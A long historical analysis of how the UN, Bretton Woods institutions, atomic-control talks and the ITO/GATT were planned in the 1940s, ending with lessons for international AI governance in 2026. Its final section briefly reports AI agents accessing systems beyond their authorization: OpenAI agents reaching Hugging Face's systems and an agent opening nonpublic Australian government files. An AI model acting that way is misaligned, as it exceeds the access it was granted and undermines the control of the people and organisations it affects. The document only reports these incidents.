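A few people in Washington could have warned the drafters about the atomic bomb. Roosevelt had approved the project, and Secretary of War Stimson, who advised the San Francisco delegation on self-defense, supervised it. Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt's death. According to Responsible Statecraft's *'A tragic illusion'* (2020), an opinion article that cites no source for this, Stimson then advised him to postpone the conference until the government had thought through the bomb's consequences. Truman kept to the date. The Senate approved the Charter twelve days after the first test and nine days before Hiroshima, so nearly all the senators voted without knowing that the weapon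 worked.

John Foster Dulles, who had advised the US delegation, said in 1953 that none of the delegates had known of the bomb when they wrote what he called "a pre-atomic-age charter". He was confident that they would otherwise have written much stronger articles on disarmament. There is reason to doubt this, because governments that had seen what the bomb could do still failed to agree on how to control it in the three years after the Charter was signed.

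#### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the members of the Security Council and Canada. The American proposal to the commission began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They reasoned that inspectors could not reliably police national plants, because the same materials can be used for power and for bombs. They therefore proposed that an international authority own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. If a government then opened its own mine or seized a plant, that alone would warn everyone else.

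Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added penalties for violations and barred any veto over them, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the first bombs. Under the plan, the United States would give up its weapons once the controls were in place.

Five days later, Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of ratification. An American government chronology in the document archive of ICAAD, a human rights organization, lists these terms but dates them a month too late. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy, so the Soviet order would have disarmed it before anyone could check what Moscow was building. The American order would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors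 while the United States still had bombs.

By December the two sides had moved closer on the veto. *1946*, a New York Herald Tribune report (Kihss, 1946), describes Gromyko as agreeing that the control agency could decide by majority in appropriate cases. He still insisted on a veto over punishment, arguing that anything else would contradict the Charter. The Commission's report suggested a way around the veto by noting that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defense under Article 51.

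#### How the votes went

The Commission considering the Baruch Plan adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, according to Kihss and a cable home from the Australian delegates, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). Several accounts, including van der Merwe and Hadshar, wrongly report that a Soviet veto defeated the plan that day. The veto came a year and a half later, in another body. Confusion is easy because the Commission had already approved the plan in principle ten days before adopting its report, also with ten votes in favor, as The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Plan Accepted* (1946) reported.

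| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | The American plan in principle | 10 to 0; Poland abstained and Gromyko took no part |
| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Its report, including the ban on vetoes | 10 to 0; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approval of the majority's plan | 9 to 2; the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, which made it a veto |
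| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | The same plan as a basis for control | 40 to 6 |

By 1948 Washington no longer expected agreement. The U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) called a Soviet yes vote "unlikely" and instructed the American delegate to use the Council debate to show the world that the majority's plan was sound and that the Soviet Union had refused it. It also told him how to send the reports to the Assembly without provoking a double veto.

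Baruch's ban on vetoes gave Moscow a defensible reason to object, but dropping it would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. The United States and the Soviet Union kept making bomb material while they negotiated, and in September 1949 Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion.

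### The army that never came

Article 43 of the Charter requires members to make armed forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, which the Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible". The Council has never concluded one. The United Nations' *Article 43*, part of the organization's study of its own practice, describes the only serious attempt to reach one.

In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee to study the question. The committee reported in April 1947, and the Council began by adopting the articles on which all five permanent members agreed. It then discussed the size of each permanent member's contribution. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in the mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in both overall strength and composition.

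If the United States offered six aircraft carriers and China had none, the "comparable" rule would let China send infantry instead. Under the Soviet rule, nobody could send a carrier unless the Council made an exception, so the weakest member in each branch would limit what the others could contribute to it. The Soviet Union presumably feared a force whose ships and long-range aircraft were mostly American and British. The Harvard Crimson reported that American officers tentatively proposed 20 divisions, 3,800 warplanes, three battleships and six carriers in June 1947.

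The five permanent members also disagreed on how soon the forces should go home after an operation. The Soviet Union wanted them withdrawn within 30 to 90 days, and the others preferred "as soon as possible". France and China wanted the right to take their troops back in a national emergency, which the other three refused. After 15 July 1947 the Council never returned to the subject.

The planners knew that the great powers might quarrel, and Hull had spelled out this risk to Roosevelt in 1943. Stalin had expected a quarrel in perhaps ten years, but it came in about two. The Charter had no arrangement for raising forces without the great powers.

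### Uniting for Peace and peacekeeping

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council's meetings, so the Council could recommend that members help the South. The troops that members sent served under American command. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could again veto any further step.

In November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stopped the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the Assembly could meet at short notice and recommend collective measures, including force. The resolution also recommended that members keep trained units ready for the United Nations until they had agreements under Article 43. The Assembly could now act despite a veto, but members did not have to follow either kind of recommendation.

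The first emergency session under the resolution dealt with the Suez Canal, which Stalin had used as his example at Yalta. Egypt nationalized the canal company in 1956. Israel, Britain and France attacked, and Britain and France vetoed the Council's resolutions on the fighting, as the Yalta formula allowed. But calling an emergency session was a procedural question, so seven members could do it over British and French objections. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister and a former chairman of the wartime food commission, proposed a United Nations force to supervise the ceasefire, and the Assembly created it within days.

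This was the first armed peacekeeping force, although the United Nations had sent unarmed observers to the Middle East in 1948. Peacekeepers go in with the consent of the government concerned and normally fire only in self-defense. The Charter does not mention them. Responsible Statecraft counts 71 missions by 2020. Peacekeepers can maintain a ceasefire that both sides want, but the drafters had intended the Council to be able to stop an aggressor that did not want one.

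### The Soviet Union stays out of the Fund

The planners at Bretton Woods had tried to keep Moscow in by raising the Soviet quota and accepting a late Soviet subscription to the Bank. The Soviet Union would have had 13 percent of the votes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin Had Chance to Join*, but it let the deadline of 31 December 1945 pass. Papers Past's *Bretton Woods Policy*, a newspaper report from the following week, describes American officials as "completely mystified". Some saw an advantage in not having to wait for Moscow before every decision.

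Pechatnov (2017), in *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference*, used Russian archives to show that Stalin's experts understood both Bretton Woods institutions well and consistently advised joining them, until the Kremlin overruled the experts for Cold War political reasons.

The lack of an American loan may also have contributed to the Soviet Union's failure to ratify Bretton Woods. *The Economic Roots of the Cold War* (Minkova, 2018) describes how Molotov asked for a $6 billion loan in January 1945. A week later Morgenthau proposed offering $10 billion on easier terms, but the two governments never agreed on a loan. In May the Americans cut back Lend-Lease shipments with a note that Moscow called a complete surprise, and the Soviet side often left American messages unanswered for months. Britain ratified Bretton Woods after the United States had promised it a loan. A similar promise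 might have strengthened the Soviet experts' case for joining, though it would not have removed the political objections.

The Fund operated without the Soviet Union, largely as an institution of countries friendly to the United States. Czechoslovakia, one of the 29 countries whose ratification created it, came under a Stalinist government in 1948 and later became the only member the Fund had forced to withdraw, according to the IMF. Russia joined in 1992.

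### Britain's 37 days of convertibility

The American loan of 1945 required Britain to make sterling convertible by 15 July 1947, well before the end of the five-year transition agreed at Bretton Woods.

In *What Went Wrong?*, Pressnell (1997) puts the sterling balances built up by Britain's wartime suppliers at about two years' worth of British imports. From 15 July 1947, a country that earned sterling from current trade could change it into dollars at the Bank of England. If Argentina sold Britain £1 million of beef, for example, it could now exchange the proceeds for about $4 million and buy American tractors. Previously, it would have had to find something to buy with sterling.

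In *Sterling's Post-War Role and Lessons from the 1947 Convertibility Crisis*, Naef (2022) used the Bank of England's daily ledgers to trace its losses, which reached about $1 billion within a month. To keep paying, Britain drew $600 million of the American loan in three installments and spent it all during the crisis. The government suspended convertibility when the Bank had to start selling its own gold. Convertibility had lasted from 15 July to 20 August (Hansard 1947).

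Officials had known that dollars would be short. A telegram printed by the U.S. State Department (1947) relays a British forecast that Britain would lose $1.5 billion in the second half of 1947, or about $60 million a week, which the British considered optimistic. Britain actually lost dollars at about four times that rate. The Spectator's *Crisis and Action* (1947) said that no expert could honestly claim to have foreseen all the ways holders turned sterling into dollars.

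The mistake was mainly in the loan agreement, because the Fund's Articles had allowed more time. American negotiators had argued in January 1945 that a long transition would tempt countries to keep their controls indefinitely. The main European currencies did not become convertible until the end of 1958, more than eleven years after the British attempt. Their governments formally accepted the obligation in 1961.

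### Why the Marshall Plan overshadowed the Bank

The World Bank's founders expected it to pay for much of Europe's reconstruction. In 1947 it made its first loans, to France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg, totaling about $500 million. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave or lent Europe $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, about 26 times as much.

The Bank could not have lent on that scale. The Americans had subscribed $3.175 billion, but under the rule agreed at Atlantic City the Bank could lend only 20 percent of its capital, or $635 million of the American share. It had to borrow the rest from investors who had no experience of it. The rule helped win over governments that did not want to pay in much, but it left the Bank too small to finance reconstruction.

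The planners greatly underestimated the cost of recovery. In 1945 officials assured Congress that they did not plan further special loans for reconstruction, but within months they asked for one for Britain. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* calls the sterling crisis a major reason for the American decision to bypass the IMF and the World Bank. The crisis probably does not explain the original offer, which Secretary of State George Marshall made in June 1947, a month before convertibility began, but it may have helped to persuade Congress to pay.

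### A Fund with few borrowers

The Fund opened for business on 1 March 1947. Pressnell's figures below combine loans with new promises of credit. Each row covers a year ending on 30 April, except the first, which covers fourteen months.

| Year | Countries assisted | Assistance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 10 | 606 |
| 1949 | 10 | 119 |
| 1950 | 4 | 52 |
| 1951 | 1 | 28 |
| 1952 | 2 | 46 |
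| 1953 | 6 | 119 |
| 1954 | 7 | 268 |
| 1955 | 3 | 49 |
| 1956 | 4 | 74 |
| 1957 | 13 | 1,986 |

From 1949 to 1956 the Fund provided an average of $94 million a year, when its members' quotas came to more than $8 billion. One of the two main reasons Pressnell gives for this low figure is a decision the Fund made in April 1948 that countries receiving Marshall aid should ask it for dollars only in "exceptional or unforeseen cases". The decision excluded most of Western Europe, where the need for dollars was greatest.

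The Fund had also claimed the right to refuse requests or attach conditions to them. Keynes and White had fought over this in 1943, and the planners had left it unclear in the Articles. In a brief from the summer of 1947, the British Treasury still considered automatic access largely won, but the American view prevailed. Joseph Gold, the Fund's General Counsel, blamed the new conditions for the "almost complete paralysis" of its lending. The planners had also provided for a shortage of dollars through the scarce-currency clause, but the Fund never invoked it.

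In 1950 European governments set up their own clearing system, the European Payments Union, which Pressnell compares to a small version of Keynes's Clearing Union. The Fund had missed the decisive early talks on European payments in 1947, apparently through an administrative oversight. It began to recover in 1952, when a new Managing Director, Ivar Rooth, made it easier for members to borrow up to the amount of their gold payments and introduced credits that a country could arrange in advance. The recovery became visible during the Suez crisis, which also led to the first armed peacekeeping force. Rooth's successor, Per Jacobsson, carried out the Fund's first big rescue by defending sterling against speculators.

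### The dollar's link to gold

The delegates at Bretton Woods assumed the United States would always have enough gold to exchange for foreign governments' dollars at $35 an ounce. In 1949 it held nearly $25 billion of gold. As trade grew, other countries wanted more dollars as reserves, and they could build up these reserves only if more dollars left the United States than came back. Each extra dollar a foreign central bank held was also a claim on the American gold stock.

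In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin pointed out that if the United States stopped the outflow of dollars, the rest of the world would run short of reserves. If the outflow continued, foreign dollar claims would eventually exceed the US gold stock and holders would lose confidence in the dollar. By 1971 the gold stock had fallen to about $10 billion, and foreign governments and central banks held more than three times that in dollars. In August President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold. Most major currencies have floated since 1973.

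In 1944 Triffin's problem was possible to foresee but hard to take seriously, since the worry then was a shortage of dollars.

### From 51 members to 193

The Charter's drafters expected colonies to move toward self-government slowly and under supervision. Time's *From Where to Where*, an article on the new Charter, noted that the powers running trust territories had promised self-government but not necessarily independence. Only eleven territories came under trusteeship. Most colonies became independent without it, starting with India in 1947. Seventeen new states joined the United Nations in 1960, sixteen of them African. The organization had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today.

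The planners considered the colonies but expected the empires to last longer than they did. The General Assembly adapted without changing its rules, since each new state received a vote. As new members joined, the Latin American republics, which had been able to block any amendment at San Francisco, lost that power. In 1960 the enlarged Assembly called for a rapid end to colonial rule.

### What the amendment rules froze

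The Security Council adapted much less. Amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. China was the only permanent member to vote in favor, but all five had ratified the change by August 1965. The number of votes needed for a decision rose from seven to nine.

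The permanent members could accept the increase from six to ten elected seats on the Security Council because it left their own seats and vetoes alone. In 1945, 46 countries shared the six elected seats, or about eight countries per seat. Now 188 share ten, or about nineteen per seat. No African or Latin American state has a permanent seat. At San Francisco, the smaller states had won provision for a review conference instead of a change to the veto. The Charter required the General Assembly to consider calling the conference in 1955. The Assembly agreed to hold it at an appropriate time but never has. Time magazine had predicted that amendment would be as difficult in 1955 as in 1945 if the great powers had not changed their views.

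The Fund's founders made amendment easier. Under its original Articles, three fifths of the members with four fifths of the votes could make most amendments, so the United States could block a change alone, but the Soviet Union could not have done so had it joined. Members used this rule in 1969 to create a new reserve asset, somewhat like Keynes's bancor, and in 1978 to legalize the floating rates they had already adopted. When the Fund lost its original purpose, its members could therefore write a new one into its Articles.

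At the United Nations, governments have mostly changed the practice without amending the Charter. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. Article 23 still lists the permanent members as the Republic of China, France, the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, the United Kingdom and the United States.

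## How much did planning in advance contribute?

Advance planning probably helped the Fund, the Bank and the United Nations a good deal, but the amount of preparation does not explain which institutions succeeded. Officials spent the most time planning the International Trade Organization, which they meant to work alongside the Fund and the Bank, but it was never established.

In the table, preparation runs from the first official plan to the opening of the talks. The last row is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a provisional agreement that grew out of the same plans as the ITO.

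| Institution | Preparation | Did the strongest powers have an agreed text at the opening? | Had anyone prepared the legislatures? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 11 months | Only Britain and the United States | No | Began without the United States |
| Fund and Bank | Nearly 3 years | Yes for the Fund; a working draft for the Bank | Yes, above all Congress | Congress and Parliament approved; the Soviet Union stayed out |
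| United Nations | 3 years | Yes, including the veto | Yes, above all the Senate | All the great powers joined |
| Civil aviation | 8 months | Not on traffic | Unclear | Common technical rules, but no general deal on traffic |
| Atomic control | 5 months | No | The plan never got that far | Soviet veto |
| ITO | More than 5 years | An outline, with disputes over trade preferences | Not for the organization | 53 countries signed; Congress never voted |
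| GATT | Nearly 5 years | A draft, with the same disputes | Congress had authorized the tariff cuts | Lasted until 1995 |

### The organization that Congress never voted on

Cordell Hull first proposed a permanent international trade congress as a congressman in 1916, but according to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*, he had no clear idea how it would work. As Secretary of State he obtained the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the President cut American tariffs by up to half in return for concessions from other countries. Congress renewed the Act for a few years at a time.

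In July 1942 James Meade, an economist in Britain's War Cabinet secretariat, proposed the first detailed plan, a "commercial union" to go with Keynes's Clearing Union. Any state that accepted the rules could join. Members would limit the protection they gave their own producers and would not discriminate against one another, except that Britain could keep its imperial preferences.

Meade and his colleagues discussed trade in Washington in September 1943, while Keynes and White were discussing money there. *Creating a Multilateral Trading System, 1943-1950* (Irwin 2017) describes the main dispute over tariffs. The British wanted every country to cut all its tariffs by the same proportion, while the Americans wanted to bargain product by product so they could spare sensitive industries. Both sides still thought they had a solid basis for continuing, and in December an American interagency committee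 recommended a convention among as many countries as possible, with an organization to run it.

The trade plans fell behind because the administration gave priority to the United Nations and the monetary system. Congress and the public knew little about the plans until Dean Acheson testified in November 1944. When State Department officials told Democratic leaders in March 1945 that they wanted power to cut all tariffs at once, the response was so discouraging that they dropped the idea and asked instead for authority to halve the existing rates item by item. An amendment to remove even this authority failed in the House by 197 votes to 174. The Senate passed the bill on 20 June 1945 by 54 votes to 21.

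That summer Canadian officials warned that a large conference would weaken any commitment to cut tariffs. They suggested that a small group of trading nations settle tariffs first and that a larger meeting then create the organization. Washington agreed, and the plan split into what became GATT and the ITO.

The State Department published its proposals in December 1945 and hoped to hold a tariff conference by the following summer. But Truman did not want to announce possible tariff cuts just before the congressional elections of November 1946, so he put the talks off until 1947. Will Clayton, who was in charge of economic policy at the State Department, supposedly said that "we need to act before the vested interests get their vests on". The Republicans won control of Congress in the November elections.

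The tariff talks went ahead in Geneva in April 1947 because Senator Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin, the Republican chairman of the Finance Committee, had made a deal with the State Department. Truman ordered that future trade agreements include an "escape clause" letting the United States withdraw a tariff cut if imports threatened serious injury to an American industry. Twenty-three countries then made 123 agreements on goods that made up about half of world trade. Truman put GATT into effect by executive order, as a stopgap until Congress approved the ITO.

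#### Havana and after

The conference on the ITO opened in Havana in November 1947. Most of the 56 countries present considered themselves underdeveloped, and each would have one vote in the organization. Many wanted to use import quotas to protect new industries.

Suppose a Latin American country had opened a textile mill in 1942 and wanted to set a quota on cloth imports. Under the Geneva draft, it would have had to ask the ITO in advance, and the ITO could have refused. The Havana text required the ITO to approve such a quota automatically if the industry had started between 1939 and 1948 and no existing trade agreement covered the product.

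The Americans offered this and other concessions to save the conference. Britain objected almost alone, and Clair Wilcox, Clayton's deputy, compared it to "a small boy standing in front of a steam roller". Fifty-three countries signed the Charter in March 1948 by Toye's count, or 54 according to *From GATT to WTO*.

Truman sent the Havana Charter to Congress in April 1949 and called it "an essential forward step in our foreign policy" (Truman 1949). Protectionists attacked it as the beginning of a world government. The National Association of Manufacturers, which favored freer trade, opposed it too, because it thought the exceptions would do more harm than good. Business groups also disliked the clauses on foreign investment, which seemed to weaken the protection their property already had.

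Wilcox had a good answer for these critics, but he could not use it in public. In May 1948 he told a private meeting of advisers that the Charter would restrain other countries while it "is not going to prevent us from doing anything that we are doing". Toye points out that this argument might have persuaded Americans but would have alienated the other governments that still had to ratify.

Clayton and other advocates of the ITO had left the administration after Havana. The Korean War then took up Congress's time, and in December 1950 the administration announced that it would not proceed with the ITO. The U.S. Department of State's *Concern of the Department of State regarding the renewal by the Congress* groups this decision with papers on renewing the trade agreements act, so officials may have given up the organization partly to protect the tariff program.

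*Personality, Ideology, and Interest* blames much of the souring of the talks on the conduct of Clayton and Sir Stafford Cripps, the British minister who defended imperial preference. Their conduct may explain the bad feeling between the British and American governments, but Britain still signed the Charter, and the ITO failed in the United States.

### Did American power decide the outcome?

The United States came out of the war as the only major industrial country with its factories intact. In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry argues that the country built binding institutions to make this advantage last. Wertheim objects that American planners accepted a world organization only after dropping the most binding promises of the League's Covenant.

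If Ikenberry is right, the United States should have wanted binding institutions, and weaker countries should have accepted them. The ITO was more binding than GATT because members could take disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose findings would have been binding. Other governments accepted the ITO, but Congress did not. Ikenberry's argument works best if the United States acts as a single player, but here the State Department and Congress wanted different things.

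American power also fell short at the Chicago aviation conference, where Britain depended on American supplies but still refused open competition.

### Did economists make the difference?

In an earlier article, *A world economy restored*, first published in 1992, Ikenberry had already written that power and interests leave important questions about Bretton Woods unresolved. His fuller account, Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, says they can explain why the postwar economy was open but not why it had the rules it did. He gives the credit for those rules to British and American economists who agreed on three things:

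- Currencies should be stable and convertible, and governments should change exchange rates only by international agreement.
- Countries in deficit should be able to draw on a common reserve, so that they would not have to cut spending and put people out of work.
- Governments should manage the world economy so that open trade did not get in the way of full employment.

In 1941 the State Department and Keynes quarreled over imperial preference. The British and American Treasuries then moved the discussion to money, where their experts could agree, and came up with a plan that both free traders and believers in economic planning could support. Ikenberry thinks this could not have happened after the First World War, when most economists wanted a quick return to the prewar system.

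On this view agreement should have been hardest on trade, and in the end it was. But the monetary historian L. S. Pressnell, commenting on Ikenberry's paper, points out that the trade experts also reached agreement, in Washington in the autumn of 1943. Politicians in both countries then backed away under pressure from farmers and others. Agreement among experts was therefore not enough to get a plan adopted. The political scientist John Odell, another commentator, adds that in the late 1960s an international group of experts favored more flexible exchange rates, but governments did not adopt its schemes for years.

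The aviation talks fit Ikenberry's argument better, since specialists agreed on navigation and safety. But a simpler explanation fits just as well. Airlines all gain from common signals, but they compete with each other for passengers.

### Was it the war?

*From GATT to WTO* argues that the ITO came too late to benefit from the support for international bodies that accompanied the end of the war. In polls in 1947 and 1948, 59 percent of Americans still favored an organization to increase trade, but only about a third had heard of GATT or the tariff program.

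The war cannot be the whole explanation, because the Senate rejected the League within a year and a half of the armistice, and the governments at Chicago failed to agree on air traffic while the fighting continued. But GATT succeeded more than two years after Germany surrendered.

GATT still depended partly on a wartime decision. Truman could put the Geneva agreements into effect because Congress had given him the authority in June 1945, while Japan was still fighting. The ITO needed a new vote in Congress, and by the time it was ready for one, the wartime mood had passed. Irwin thinks the Republican Congress might well have rejected the Geneva tariff cuts if it had been asked to approve them.

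An ITO treaty would also have been at risk in the summer of 1945. Even with Roosevelt's recent election victory and a friendly Congress, the administration came within twelve votes of losing the tariff authority in the House. A law needing only a simple majority in both houses might have passed, though probably with many conditions.

### What preparation explains

The success of these projects corresponds much more closely to whether the strongest powers had agreed on a text and a legislature had taken part than to how much time officials spent planning. Officials spent the most time on the ITO, yet it failed. The Fund and the United Nations had both an agreed text and a legislature's participation, while the League lacked the legislature's participation.

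However, governments can usually agree on a text early only if their interests are not too far apart. The early text may therefore partly result from the same agreement that made the institution possible. At Chicago, Britain and the United States had Canada's compromise draft months in advance but still could not agree on how to share the passengers.

The ITO also differs from the Fund in too many ways to be a proper control. Tariffs affected particular factories and farms, whose owners lobbied, while few voters understood exchange rates. The Fund's members voted according to their quotas, which gave Washington a large say, but the ITO's members would have had one vote each. The Havana conference took place after the Marshall Plan had claimed the attention of senior officials and the sterling crisis had made Britain more cautious. Any of these differences could have defeated the ITO even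 if its text had been finished in 1944.

There are also very few cases, and historians write about them because they were important. Even in the successful cases, governments did not adopt some careful plans, such as Keynes's Clearing Union and Welles's regional councils. Other successes had hardly any preparation, such as the first armed peacekeeping force, which the General Assembly created within days in 1956. The war, American power, memories of the Depression and years of drafting all coincided in 1944 and 1945, so comparing cases cannot cleanly separate their effects.

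Preparation probably mattered because time was short. The political opening lasted roughly from 1944 to 1946. Officials who had a text ready could use that opening, but the trade planners could not, although they had begun almost as early as the monetary planners. Odell makes a similar, more general point that a sound proposal has an edge over its rivals if its backers can produce it at short notice.

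### What planning could do and what it could not

Planning made the conferences faster. Bretton Woods took three weeks, while Havana, where delegates had a draft but no prior agreement on its terms, took about four months. An agreed text also gave the other governments something definite to amend, so at San Francisco they could change a good deal without starting again.

Early drafts also revealed objections while officials could still address them. The State Department learned in March 1945 that Congress would not accept across-the-board tariff cuts, and dropping the proposal probably saved the authority on which GATT rested. Nobody had sounded out Congress in the same way about the ITO's rules on quotas and investment, partly because delegates wrote some of the most unpopular ones at the last minute.

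Planning could not make governments agree on how to divide a market, or win votes in Congress. In March 1945, eight months after Bretton Woods, the chairman of the House Banking Committee told Morgenthau that most of its members opposed the bill on the Fund and the Bank. Roosevelt and Morgenthau had taken Republican leaders from the relevant committees to the conference, but that was not enough. The Treasury hired a publicist and helped journalists write favorable pieces, including a magazine article titled "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation wrote to 1.8 million stores and asked people to contact Congress. By mid-May, before either house had voted, mail to Congress was heavily in favor of the bill.

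## Which of these conditions exist for AI, and what would have to be prepared?

Few of the conditions that helped the planners of the 1940s exist for AI in December 2026. The United States and China are rivals, President Trump opposes global regulation, and neither government has announced that it is drafting a treaty. But the two governments have started to talk about the risks, and officials in Washington, Beijing and London all say that humans must stay in control of AI.

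### Who draws the comparison, and who doubts it

Van der Merwe and Hadshar make the comparison most directly, in a note published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They tentatively conclude that the United States and Britain did most of the work on the Charter before the San Francisco conference, that American politics strongly shaped it, and that scholars and private groups played a significant part. They do not turn these observations into a plan for AI.

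They also point out how much depended on circumstance. In their view, France got its permanent seat on the Security Council largely because Churchill wanted another European power there. The seat has lasted more than eighty years, so the founders of an AI institution may have to live with their choice of members for a long time.

A second paper, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively favors building artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a project run by several governments. AGI here means a system that can do almost any useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper argues more confidently that somebody should work out the details now, in case an event suddenly changes what politicians will accept. The State Department's planners of 1942 were in a different position, because they already had public support and expected to lose it.

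Others doubt that such comparisons apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Critics of the analogy argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. They also argue that private groups do much of the research and that people disagree about the risks. Hatz still thinks the analogy is useful, partly because researchers can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

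AI's many uses matter less to this comparison than to the nuclear one, because the Charter regulated how governments behave rather than any particular technology. Private ownership, disagreement about the danger and the speed of change matter equally to both.

### What governments have done so far

| Date | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | China announces a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Nothing yet |
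| July 2026 | The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in Geneva | More talks, with the next Dialogue due in May 2027 |
| 25 September 2026 | The White House announces a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents | Exchanging views and setting up the channel |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the heads of large AI companies sign an accord | Internal controls, with no penalties |
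| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | An unwritten understanding on military decisions |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain calls for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Nothing yet |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions of the September agreement from the White House and the Chinese State Council. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

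In a speech before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

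Bessent is also the main source for what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he told CNBC the day after the summit that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included this point. According to China's news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The understanding is therefore looser than the Atlantic Charter, which Roosevelt and Churchill did not sign but both their governments published.

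Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Yet after the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times. He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Trump may see no contradiction, since he can reject a global regulator and still make a bargain with Xi.

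At home he has relied on the September accord with the companies. Görgen's critical commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) describes the accord as leaving audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority that receives reports or can impose sanctions.

The United Nations gives every state a forum. It has the Global Dialogue and an independent scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary meeting for 15 December, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

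China's alternative is less developed. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen international instruments and bodies from 0 to 5 by counting how many of five features each had: a settled membership, rules for voting, a budget, a secretariat and a published charter. WAICO scored 1 in June 2026, when it had little more than a name, a host city (Shanghai) and a statement of purpose.

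Britain wants to make AI the main subject of its year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham, the Prime Minister, presents his country as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently unite behind the principle of human control, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes that the G20 will agree on his compact at its Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the four safeguards he proposed:

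- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts check how companies manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

### Rivals without a common enemy

The Allies of the 1940s already met constantly because they were fighting the same war. Washington and Beijing have no common enemy, and each treats the other as its main competitor. After Shenzhen, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Frudd also quotes Bessent's claim that any AI attack comes from Chinese models and that American companies are the best defense against them. Not every attack does, because OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

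AI might take the place of a common enemy. The UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face breach one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how people could lose control of AI. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened nonpublic files on a government health statistics site. In Britain, Burnham said AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. So far the harm is small compared with the failures of the 1930s. Biometric Update notes that an Australian review found no access to sensitive personal data, and the British authorities have not established who carried out the attack there.

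A shared danger was also not enough in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling the atomic bomb. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. On this reasoning, Washington and Beijing would have to feel equally exposed to AI, but Bessent's confidence in the American lead suggests that Washington does not.

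### A leading power that resists being bound

The United States leads in AI, as it led in industry and finance in 1945. Trump ranks China second and thinks no other country is close. Other countries need American chips, as they needed American dollars then. Roosevelt's officials used dollars to draw other countries into common institutions, but the present administration uses chips mainly to keep China behind. It restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, though it licenses the sale of some, such as Nvidia's H200.

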